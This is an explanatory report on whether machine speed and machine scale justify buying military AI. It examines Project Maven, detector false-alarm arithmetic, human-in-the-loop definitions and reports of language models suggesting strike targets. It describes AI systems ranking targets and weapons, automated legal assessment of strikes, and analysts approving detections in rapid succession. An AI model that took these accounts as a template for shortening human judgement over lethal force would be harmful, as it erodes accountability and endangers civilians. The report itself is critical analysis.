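# Machine speed and machine scale as reasons to buy military AI

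## What machine speed and machine scale mean in defence

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, guide weapons and do administrative work. Defence ministries usually say they are buying it for intelligence and combat because sensors now collect more data than staff can read, and because future fighting may leave people too little time to decide. The UK Ministry of Defence gives both reasons on one page of its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), writing that new technologies "generate massive volumes of data" and that the tempo they allow is likely to "compress decision times dramatically" and often to require "responses at machine speed".

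Machine speed is a pace of analysis or decision, often seconds or less, that people cannot match unaided. Machine scale is a volume of data, or a number of decisions, larger than the available staff could handle by hand. Officials tend to combine the two under a third phrase, decision advantage, which means understanding a situation and acting on it sooner or better than an opponent. Britain's defence ministry put decision advantage first among the outcomes it wanted from AI, and its description mentions "better-informed" decisions and "machine-speed responses" in the same line. A system can speed up responses without making decisions better informed, or the reverse.

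### One task, two claims

A surveillance drone films for hours, and analysts go through the footage, note the vehicles, people and buildings that matter, and send a report to whoever needs it. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025) said its workforce could not keep up with incoming data, including millions of hours of video. It wanted software to pick out 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State.

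Suppose ten drones each film for twenty hours a day, producing 200 hours of footage. Watching all of it would take twenty-five eight-hour shifts without a break. Software that scans it overnight and gives one analyst a short list of clips in the morning works at machine scale. But if the commander meets the staff at nine each day to decide where to send patrols, the decision still comes at nine, though it now draws on more footage.

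Software can add speed without adding scale. Suppose one drone is filming one road, and an analyst is already watching all the footage. Software that marks a rocket launcher within a second of its appearance may save the twenty seconds the analyst would have needed, but it does not increase the amount of footage examined. Those seconds matter if a nearby crew can act on the warning at once.

The two claims also need different tests. To test scale, an evaluator has to know how many real objects the software missed across all that footage and how many false ones it reported. To test speed, the evaluator has to time the whole path from the event to the action, including the steps that involve no software.

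Official examples often mix machine speed and machine scale. In May 2021, soldiers of Britain's 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade, on an exercise in Estonia, tried a machine-learning tool that processed data about the terrain and surroundings. The UK Ministry of Defence said the tool cut planning time significantly and produced results as good as the human team's or better, but gave no figures for either claim. The ministry also said the tool handled vast quantities of data, and called the trial an early step towards "machine-speed command and control".

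Combat statistics have the same ambiguity. Wired-Gov's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), a notice of a longer commentary, repeats the claim that US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, a tempo it calls unachievable by humans alone. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The figure is better evidence of scale than of quick decisions, because it does not show when the targets were chosen, and staffs can prepare target lists long before a war begins.

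### The kill chain and the OODA loop

Two models of how forces fight often come up in arguments about speed. One is the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In between, people or machines have to confirm what the object is, track it, choose a weapon and approve the attack. Claims about scale mostly concern the early steps, where data accumulates. Claims about speed concern the time through the whole chain, so time saved at one step can be lost waiting for the next.

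The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. A person or force observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes the effect and begins again. Boyd was thinking of a contest, in which the side that completes the loop faster changes the situation while the other is still responding to the previous one, so the slower side's actions fit the facts less and less. Comparing speed alone ignores how well each side orients, which means making sense of what it observes with the help of experience and expectation. If a force orients wrongly, moving faster only makes it act on its mistake sooner.

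*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the observe-orient-decide-act loop to show where decision-support systems help. These systems analyse data and recommend actions, while a person formally decides. They help with observing and orienting by combining scattered reports into one picture, and with deciding by generating and ranking courses of action, such as pairings of aircraft, weapons and targets. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s. Early versions followed decision trees that specialists wrote by hand, but developers now train many systems on large datasets.

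### Support systems, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The idea is older than the current enthusiasm for AI. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters, and it arguably met the Pentagon's definition, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis on the US law and policy site Just Security.

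A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action, and a human on the loop if a person supervises and can intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, have a human in the loop. Operator-supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons have a human out of the loop. A guided missile that steers itself after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if a person picked its target, so a human in the loop does not necessarily control the weapon until impact.

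The same machine can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person watches. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision on each attack, which would put the human in the loop. The difference depends on procedure and settings as much as on engineering. Machine speed makes on-the-loop supervision especially difficult, because a person who can stop an attack needs enough time to notice that something is wrong.

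Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can meet that standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. These definitions come from the directive's January 2023 version. In June, the White House told the Pentagon to update that version within 90 days (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

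Decision-support software fits badly into this scheme. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a program that recommends a thousand targets but does not fire at them. Yet such a program may do more to determine who is attacked than any single missile's guidance system. According to Just Security, it is unclear where the Pentagon's definitions would place AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

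### How a military purchase normally works

All of these systems reach the armed forces through procurement, the process by which a ministry acquires goods and services. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divide a typical purchase into six phases:

1. assessment of operational requirements
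2. specification of technical requirements
3. exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders
4. evaluation, negotiation and selection
5. contract and delivery management
6. review

For the drone-video software, the ministry would first establish that analysts are missing things that matter and that software is a sensible remedy. In the second phase, it would turn this into requirements a supplier can meet and a tester can check, such as the share of vehicles the program must find and the number of false alarms it may raise. The ministry would then look for suppliers, invite and compare bids, negotiate, and choose a supplier. After that, it would manage the contract and delivery, then review how the purchase turned out.

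Ministries built this sequence around complex hardware. Goussac and Boulanin give the example of the F-35 fighter, which began as a concept in the mid-1990s and whose first aircraft arrived in 2011. By contrast, representatives of the AI companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that they measured product timelines in weeks or months.

Besides taking a long time, buying in a fixed sequence assumes that the requirement will not change before delivery, yet developers keep retraining AI systems on new data. For software, the six phases therefore often overlap and repeat. Software engineers already knew of this problem in the 1980s, when Barry Boehm proposed a "spiral" of repeated development cycles because the one-way sequence worked poorly for complex software.

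Machine learning systems are also harder to test than aircraft parts, which behave the same way given the same inputs under the same conditions, and which engineers have decades of practice in checking. Engineers test machine learning mainly through simulations and field trials, which give a partial picture of how a system might fail, and they often cannot trace why it produced a particular output. Officials use the slow steps that suppliers complain about to ask whether the ministry needs a system and whether it works. Goussac and Boulanin count these steps as safeguards as well as delays.

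In this debate, "speed" also means the pace at which a ministry buys and updates software, which need not depend on the pace of combat. A navy might need years of testing before it trusts a defence system that reacts in half a second, and an intelligence office might want monthly updates to a tool that its analysts use without time pressure.

### How the justification took shape

The claim that tempo itself can defeat an opponent came from ideas Boyd developed in briefings during the 1970s and 1980s. The claim about rivals became prominent in 2014 and 2015 with the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy. The name refers to two earlier attempts to offset an adversary's advantages through technology, first with nuclear weapons and then with precision weapons. As Goussac and Boulanin summarise the strategy, the United States and its allies had to use AI and other emerging technologies to keep their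 edge over Russia and China. They cite a January 2015 speech by Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense.

Work also signed the memorandum that founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) gave the team a task that involved both volume and speed, turning an "enormous volume of data" into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Work opened the memorandum with the need to stay ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". The team's first task was narrower, to help analysts with drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. The volume of video would have been a problem even if no rival had bought AI. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) assured readers that the AI would not be launching weapons. Maven has since grown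 into software that also supports targeting.

In a January 2026 order to make the US military an "AI-first" force, the Department of War (2026) called military AI a race in which "speed wins", largely meaning the speed of learning and adoption. The emphasis had moved from getting through a backlog of video to buying faster across the whole department.

### The argument in full

Officials seldom set the reasoning out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows:

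1. Sensors and networks produce more data than the available people can examine.
2. AI can process that data reliably enough for military use.
3. The side that decides faster wins, or at least gains an important advantage.
4. Rivals will adopt AI for the same purposes.
5. Ministries must therefore buy AI quickly, and shorten the human steps that slow its use.

The first four are premises and the fifth is the conclusion. Each premise can be true or false regardless of the others. Analysts may have more footage than they can watch while the software on offer mistakes tractors for tanks, so buying it would only produce more wrong leads. Reliability also varies with the task, since counting aircraft on a runway is easier than judging what a man with a shovel is doing at the roadside. The third premise is most plausible for a ship under missile attack and much less plausible for a commander watching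 a house, who may learn more by waiting a day. Rivals may well adopt AI and gain little from it.

Goussac and Boulanin observe that companies have promoted AI as the answer to a "bandwidth" problem. This pitch combines the first premise, for which there is much evidence, with the second, and the companies' sales depend on the second. The researchers also caution that precise information about AI in recent wars is scarce, which makes its effect hard to evaluate.

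Someone can accept all four premises and support buying quickly without accepting the rest of the conclusion, that human steps should be shortened. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence came close to asserting all four premises and wanted to buy faster. Yet it made teams of people and machines its default approach, arguing that military action "demands applied human judgement and accountability".

The case for shortening response times also assumes that the human step takes up most of the time. A strike might take sixty minutes from detection to impact, for example, with thirty-five for analysts to study the footage, five for a commander to approve the attack and twenty for an aircraft to arrive. Software that cut the analysis to one minute would reduce the total to twenty-six minutes, and removing the commander as well would reduce it to twenty-one. But if a missile were thirty seconds from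 a ship, waiting five minutes for approval would make any defence impossible.

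## The scale argument: more data than analysts can read

The claim that sensors collect more than people can examine rests on a few figures, most of them from people who sell imagery, run intelligence agencies or built the software that sorts the data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, an American satellite company, told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses this estimate because there is no precise public data on the military's own backlog before Maven.

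The estimate is arithmetically plausible. Wyand (2022), in *Space Based Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, put Maxar's capacity at 3.8 million square kilometres a day. Over 85 working years of 2,000 hours each, one analyst would have a little under three minutes per square kilometre, which is not excessive for someone searching for vehicles. Keeping up with every day's collection would take about 31,000 such analysts. In January 2025 the chief executive of Maxar Intelligence told University of Colorado Boulder (2025) that new satellites would raise capacity above 6 million square kilometres a day, which would take one analyst about 134 years to read at the same pace. But no armed force needs every square kilometre read, and the estimate does not measure how many questions went unanswered because analysts lacked time.

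Official estimates run much higher. *Remarks as prepared for Robert Cardillo* forecast that it would take eight million analysts to read the next 20 years of commercial satellite imagery by hand. Cardillo was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon agency that analyses such imagery. Federal News Network gave the agency's figure as six million. At the pace in Maxar's estimate, eight million analysts could read about 260 times the imagery Maxar could collect in 2022, so the forecast depended on enormous growth in imagery or on much slower reading.

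The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists went further, writing that American spy planes and satellites collect more raw data each day than the Pentagon's entire workforce could analyse in their lifetimes. For three million people with forty-year careers, that would be 120 million working years, over a million times Maxar's figure. A claim of that size is probably a figure of speech, although military sensors do collect far more than Maxar's satellites.

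During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to CSIS, there were consistently more drone cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days looking for tiny anomalies in video, and that "scaling operations meant scaling people" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book about Project Maven, described five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

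Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven from 2017 to 2021, described a different problem. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. These are one man's recollections in round numbers, but if they are roughly right, a ministry would gain more from software that speeds up gathering than from software that speeds up analysis. In every 100 hours of work, a program that did all the analysis instantly would save three hours, while one that halved the gathering time would free more than 48, giving analysts about 17 times as long for analysis.

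### From raw feeds to a checked detection

Software for this work has to collect feeds, convert their formats, detect objects, fuse sources and rank the results before a person validates them. A force looking for mobile rocket launchers, for example, receives data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted radio traffic. Systems like Maven collect this data automatically, whereas an analyst before them might have had to consult several disconnected terminals, sometimes working from printouts. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had risen significantly since. Each extra source also brings its own faults, and a user looking at a single map may not notice that a feed has stopped or that a record is years out of date. This danger comes up again with the strike on Minab in Iran.

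Many sensors use custom formats that other systems cannot easily read. Converting the data to a common format puts a drone's picture of a launcher and a radio signal from the same field on one map, without anyone retyping coordinates. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot, because a wrong position looks as precise as a right one. If one system uses local time and another uses a time two hours behind, a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can appear 100 kilometres from where it is. Manson described a real case of a bad coordinate in her interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. In Afghanistan in 2001, US forces were calling in a strike when the device they were using ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had reset the target's coordinates to its own location, and the missile hit the Americans.

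Object detection saves analysts the most viewing time. A computer-vision model scans each image and draws a box around anything that resembles what its developers trained it to find. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The first algorithms used on video in Somalia assessed each frame separately, so labels flickered on and off. The algorithms also picked up everything in view. Analysts found all this distracting and soon stopped using them. The form of the label also mattered, because a solid blob, unlike a box, can hide whether a man has a weapon on his shoulder.

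Once the software has detections, it can match them with other reports, a process called fusion. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. An analyst no longer has to compare them by hand, and a second source can expose a false alarm from the first. But fusion can also record two launchers as one, or one launcher as two. If three people repost the same photograph of an explosion, a poorly designed system may count the posts as three independent reports.

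The resulting list may still run to thousands of entries, so the software ranks them, perhaps by type of object, model score or rules that users set, to direct analysts' time to where it seems most useful. Analysts may never look at entries near the bottom, though, and a launcher under camouflage netting is likely to score low because it is hidden, which is also why it is worth finding. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent chance of being right only if someone has compared the model's scores with what was really there.

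Finally, a person accepts or rejects the label. CSIS says that Maven makes this quick and simple, and that it can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. But in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), an officer described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Careful validation can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a launcher that the detector missed, because the analyst never sees that image.

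### Why most flags can be wrong

The following numbers are hypothetical. An agency cuts a day's imagery into 1,000,000 tiles, of which 1,000 contain a target. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the tiles with targets (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the tiles without them (its false-positive rate).

The detector therefore flags 900 real targets and misses 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,000 empty tiles, which adds 9,990 false flags. Only about 8 per cent of the 10,890 flags are correct.

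At 30 seconds a tile, one person would need about 8,333 hours to look at every tile, or about 91 hours to look at only the flagged ones. To finish in one eight-hour shift, the agency would need more than a thousand analysts for the full set, or twelve for the flags. So the software can be wrong in over nine flags out of ten and still save almost 99 per cent of the work. Measured this way, the scale argument is strong, and it does not require the agency to drop the human check.

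The result changes a great deal with the detector and the surroundings:

| Illustrative case | Real targets flagged | False flags | Targets missed | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% | 91 hours |
| False-positive rate of 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 100 | 47% | 16 hours |
| 100,000 tiles hold targets | 90,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 | 91% | 825 hours |
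| Two independent detectors must agree | 810 | about 100 | 190 | 89% | 8 hours |

With a hundred times as many targets, the same detector's flags go from mostly false to mostly correct. A supplier who demonstrates it on images of a crowded tank park can truthfully report that nine flags in ten were correct. The buyer may then use it to search open countryside, where nine in ten will be false.

The last row shows what fusion can achieve, although it also misses more targets. This result holds only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. A good wooden decoy may fool two cameras at once, in which case the second camera raises confidence without providing any new evidence.

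Rejecting a false flag takes an analyst 30 seconds, but accepting one lets a false target through. If reviewers keep all 900 real targets and reject 99 per cent of the false flags, they still accept about 100 false targets, and one entry in ten on the final list is wrong.

Misses are harder to find, because they are scattered among 989,110 tiles that nobody reads. If an agency spent another 83 hours checking a random sample of 10,000 of those tiles, it should expect to find about one missed target, far too few to show whether the detector's recall is 90 per cent or 80.

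### Detectors against human analysts

Published comparisons of real systems with people are scarce, and the most useful one is now dated. In results made public in 2024, human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user of Maven, identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. These percentages do not separate missed objects from false alarms, so they do not show how much checking the software would require.

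The people were clearly better at the images they looked at, but software can still find more targets if it scans all the imagery and people run out of time. Suppose the targets are spread evenly across the imagery and the staff can read a tenth of it. If the percentages are the share of targets found, the staff would find about eight of every hundred targets. Software that scanned everything would flag sixty, though someone would still have to separate them from the false alarms. Experienced analysts would narrow the gap because they don't pick images at random.

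Accuracy also depends heavily on place and weather. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines because people there walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. At sea, spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the software lose track of a ship.

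Developers can repair some of this quickly. Manson told Bateman that early in the 2022 invasion, the American team gathered more satellite imagery, trained the models on the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv, and pressed the technology companies to improve the algorithms overnight. Kraus writes that by May the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. The team had also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. A force that enters a war in unfamiliar country may therefore have to start with poor models and improve them while people are already relying on the results.

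False alarms lasted longer. Well after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven was still making ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false detections, which would take 83 hours to review at 30 seconds each. That is close to the burden in the illustration above. In Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at first, and special operators disconnected the software. They started using it again only after a Maven contractor had worked beside them and helped to adjust it.

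Software has outperformed human analysts in particular cases. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. In another case, just before a drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, it detected him in under a second. Both cases show that a detector can protect people as well as find targets, but they are anecdotes from a programme that needed successes. Because a system that marks everything in view would also mark the shepherd, one would need to know how many other things Maven flagged in those 40 seconds to judge its performance.

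More recent claims come with less detail. Stanley told Congress in 2026 that advanced AI can sift vast datasets faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone", but he gave no figure for accuracy. Defense One (2026) reported that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes with the targets already marked, which is a measure of speed. The US Army's V Corps used Maven in a 2026 exercise, and DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, a military news release, says it helped analysts go through thousands of hours of video. There seems to be no public counterpart from 2025 or 2026 to the comparison of 84 and 60 per cent. Today's models may well do much better than those of 2024, but legislators and allied ministries have little published evidence to check this.

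An analyst's job involves more than recognising objects. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that AI models now automate large parts of imagery analysis but have limited ability to interpret context as analysts do. A detector might find every lorry at a depot without showing whether they are bringing shells or flour. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, calls AI "a narrow, faulty tool" whose limits the US military is still discovering. Much of the public evidence on both sides comes from her interviews, and Kraus concedes that her sources may sometimes have given her a curated view. Maven's budget is classified, and the programme has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, so few outsiders could check her account against the records.

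### Too much collection, or too little sharing

Analysts may be overloaded partly because armed forces collect too much data. Maxar told Defense One (2024) that demand for satellite imagery has grown as more satellites have gone into orbit. Better software could also increase demand. When a machine can scan ten times as much video, commanders have a reason to order ten times as much, and people will have more false alarms to check.

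Analysts may also spend up to half their time on familiar activities in places where everybody is already looking. Lopez's *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* attributes this estimate to Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis. Kalweit took it as a reason to buy AI, which could watch the familiar places while people studied the unfamiliar ones. A sceptic might answer that if several offices are watching the same airfield, having only one of them do it would be cheaper.

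The better reply to the charge of over-collection is that nobody knows in advance which image will matter. Cardillo recalled that in his day an image that no one examined "went into the library", where an analyst might fetch it later. After a rocket attack, investigators can go back through stored footage and trace the launcher to the shed it came from. They could not do this if the force had filmed only what its staff had time to watch. This is a good reason to collect more than anyone can read, but it also weakens Maxar's 85 years as evidence of a crisis, because images that no one has examined can still be useful later.

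There is stronger evidence that poor data sharing is a problem. Stanley himself described analysts "swiveling between eight disconnected screens" and a workflow that ran on PowerPoint slides. CSIS notes that in April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, listed restrictive data rules among the problems holding back the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons. When the Maven team wanted to build an algorithm for finding submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after each mission. Better computer vision could not have recovered those recordings. The team eventually got the data, after some resistance from the Navy.

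In 2011, American forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data platform to combine records that different units had kept separately. They found that they had raided one location at least 20 times. According to Kraus, AI was not involved until several years later. The discovery is therefore good evidence for combining records, but suppliers should not count it as evidence for machine learning.

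Stanley answers by treating the two as one product. He concedes that the best computer-vision models "mean nothing inside a broken workflow", and he says Maven's real breakthrough was to build technology around the way people make decisions. This makes sense, because joining up the feeds does not reduce the amount of data in them. An analyst who once had three sources and can now open 179 has more to read, and so needs a detector more.

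Data sharing and object detection are separate purchases, with separate prices and different ways of failing. If drone video is going unwatched, an object detector is a reasonable solution. An office whose staff spend the day fetching files from other offices may benefit more from common formats and permission to share.

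## How the Maven Smart System turns data into strike options

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines data sharing, object detection and the preparation of strike options. After an analyst confirms a target, the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it and sends a strike request to a commander. A rise in output could therefore come from better detection, better data sharing or faster handling of strike requests, and the best-known figures for Maven do not separate the three.

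### From drone video to a targeting platform

Robert Work, whose 2017 memorandum founded Project Maven, intended it for more than drone video. Manson told Hendrix that Work distinguished "autonomy on the move", meaning drones and robots, from "autonomy at rest", a digital system that would find targets and match them with weapons. Manson said in an interview with The Wire China that the team did not use the word "targeting" for several years, even internally, although some of its founders had always intended the project for that purpose.

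Drew Cukor, who ran the project, first wanted Google to supply the detection algorithms and a map to display the results. According to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026), more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company let its contract lapse. Cukor then went to Palantir, which spent six months building a pilot in competition with other firms. Palantir is still the main contractor, but companies such as Amazon and Microsoft produced detection algorithms, and Manson counts more than fifty firms that contributed to the platform.

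The 18th Airborne Corps turned the pilot into a working tool through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a 90-day cycle in which developers changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and the developers changed it again. The corps commander judged progress more by how efficiently the staff could target than by whether the software had reached its planned milestones.

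The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These totals do not show how many users are involved in choosing targets.

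### One launcher, from feed to damage check

The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated the steps from data to strike options, and CSIS and Probasco describe most of them. Suppose a drone is filming a road as a rocket launcher moves along it. The video enters the system as one of its feeds. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had 179 such feeds in 2024. A computer-vision model finds the vehicle in the video and draws a yellow box around it.

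An analyst sees the box over the live video and can open radar or intercepted signals for the same spot without leaving the map. The analyst then accepts or rejects the label. Accepting it settles what the object is, but someone has to decide separately whether to attack it, because a correctly labeled launcher might be parked beside a clinic.

In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers narrow the list of candidates to lawful, valid targets and rank them by priority. The map shows them where friendly forces and civilians are, to the extent that the underlying data is correct. Software may now help with the legal step too. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, writes that the system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. How the system displays that evaluation matters a good deal, because a list of unresolved questions would prompt an officer to think more than a green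 tick would.

Next, the operator selects the launcher and the software proposes ways to hit it. The screen compares the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. According to the Guardian, the recommendations are also based on weapon stocks and past performance against similar targets. The operator chooses, but the ranking depends on which factors the designers included and how much weight they gave each. If time counts most, an artillery battery that can fire in three minutes would rank above a jet that is twelve minutes away, even where the jet's smaller bomb would be safer for the people living nearby.

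The request then goes up the chain of command. Once a commander approves it, the order goes to the unit that will fire. Most of the time saved here probably comes from ordinary integration, because staff used to move detections by hand between separate systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the number of systems Maven replaced at "six, eight, ten".

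Probasco notes that the software adapts its display, and the data it makes available, to each user's role and clearance. This is sensible for security and for sharing with allies. But a commander could approve a strike on a target shown as a tidy symbol without seeing the blurred video the analyst saw, unless the designers put the video on the commander's screen or the commander asks for it.

After the strike, operators watch the site through drones or satellites, and analysts record the damage in the same system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the software can review these assessments and produce new target lists within minutes. The new lists depend on accurate damage assessment, which was a weak point in Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms had trouble with turretless tanks and so could not assess damage. A wrong assessment can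 send a second missile at a wreck or take a working launcher off the list.

According to the developers, people used to act at six points in this cycle. When Manson was reporting in 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing them at three of those points, and a person was starting to supervise at another. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

### What language models add

Maven gained a large language model in late 2024, when Palantir connected Anthropic's Claude to it. An officer can now ask in ordinary language for a list of radar stations instead of building a search.

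Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, covers several such tools. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and run their own analyses. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build functions without writing code. Another feature, which includes a library of disclosure policy, helps staff work out what intelligence they may share with allies and then send it. That work is now slow and dull, and automating part of it could save considerable time without affecting strike decisions. The documentation is good evidence that these tools exist, but not of how well they perform.

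The more dramatic examples come from demonstrations. In a 2023 Palantir video, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and moves one forward in the same window. The scenario was invented and the features were still only planned. A March 2026 company blog post goes further, describing an AI agent that takes in detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. This example also comes from the supplier, but it fits what Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson. Batir said language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. For instance, if a detector had marked every lorry at a depot for a month, an analyst could ask on which nights the number jumped.

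Reports from the Iran war suggest a larger role. The Washington Post, citing two people familiar with the system, reported that Maven and Claude had "suggested hundreds of targets" during planning, with coordinates and an order of importance, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, rejects the idea that AI picks the targets and describes targeting as a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both accounts can be true, because software can propose a target that a person then has to approve. The proposal still affects which places people consider.

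Claude is no longer in the system, after a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports Michael saying that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. In October Sankar listed models that users can choose from when they build applications, including models from xAI, OpenAI and Google and open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

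Sankar added that the change had no operational impact. The leading models may now be interchangeable for this work, or the work may depend on them less than one would think from the publicity. Neither official offered test results that would help show which explanation is right. The reports of language models being used in the opening of the Iran war concern Claude, so they provide little evidence about its replacements.

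### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which handled targets likely to move or disappear. The cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps used roughly 20.

Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The comparison therefore rests largely on accounts from people who had built or used the system. When Probasco makes the comparison, she does not specify whether "performance" means the number of targets, the time taken for each or the share that were correct. She had a reason to say little, because the system was in operational use and she considered its details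 unsuitable for publication.

The 2003 cell is also an awkward baseline. Scarlet Dragon starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets, whereas the cell faced an enemy that hid and shot back. Communications, satellites and drones improved in the twenty years between them, independently of Maven. The staff numbers also depend on who is counted. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and if their engineers were tuning models during the exercises, people outside the room were doing some of the labour. The obvious test would be to run the same exercise with and without Maven and count everyone who worked on it, including the companies' engineers.

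Even if Maven cut the staff needed only tenfold, from 200 people to 20, rather than a hundredfold, any army would want it. The claim is good evidence that Maven greatly reduces staff work, but not that it does so a hundredfold.

Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people sharing that work would each have 72 seconds per decision, if nobody checked anyone else's. Probasco reports that the corps had not yet reached that rate.

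### Tenfold, then fivefold

An unnamed official at the NGA, the Pentagon's imagery agency, told Manson that US forces could strike fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 with language models as well. CSIS repeats that official's figures as a tenfold and a fivefold increase in "targeting speed", which together would be a fiftyfold increase.

But the official was describing capacity. A force can process ten times as many targets a day by working on ten at once, even if each takes as long as before. That is a gain in scale, whereas hitting a launcher before it drives away requires speed.

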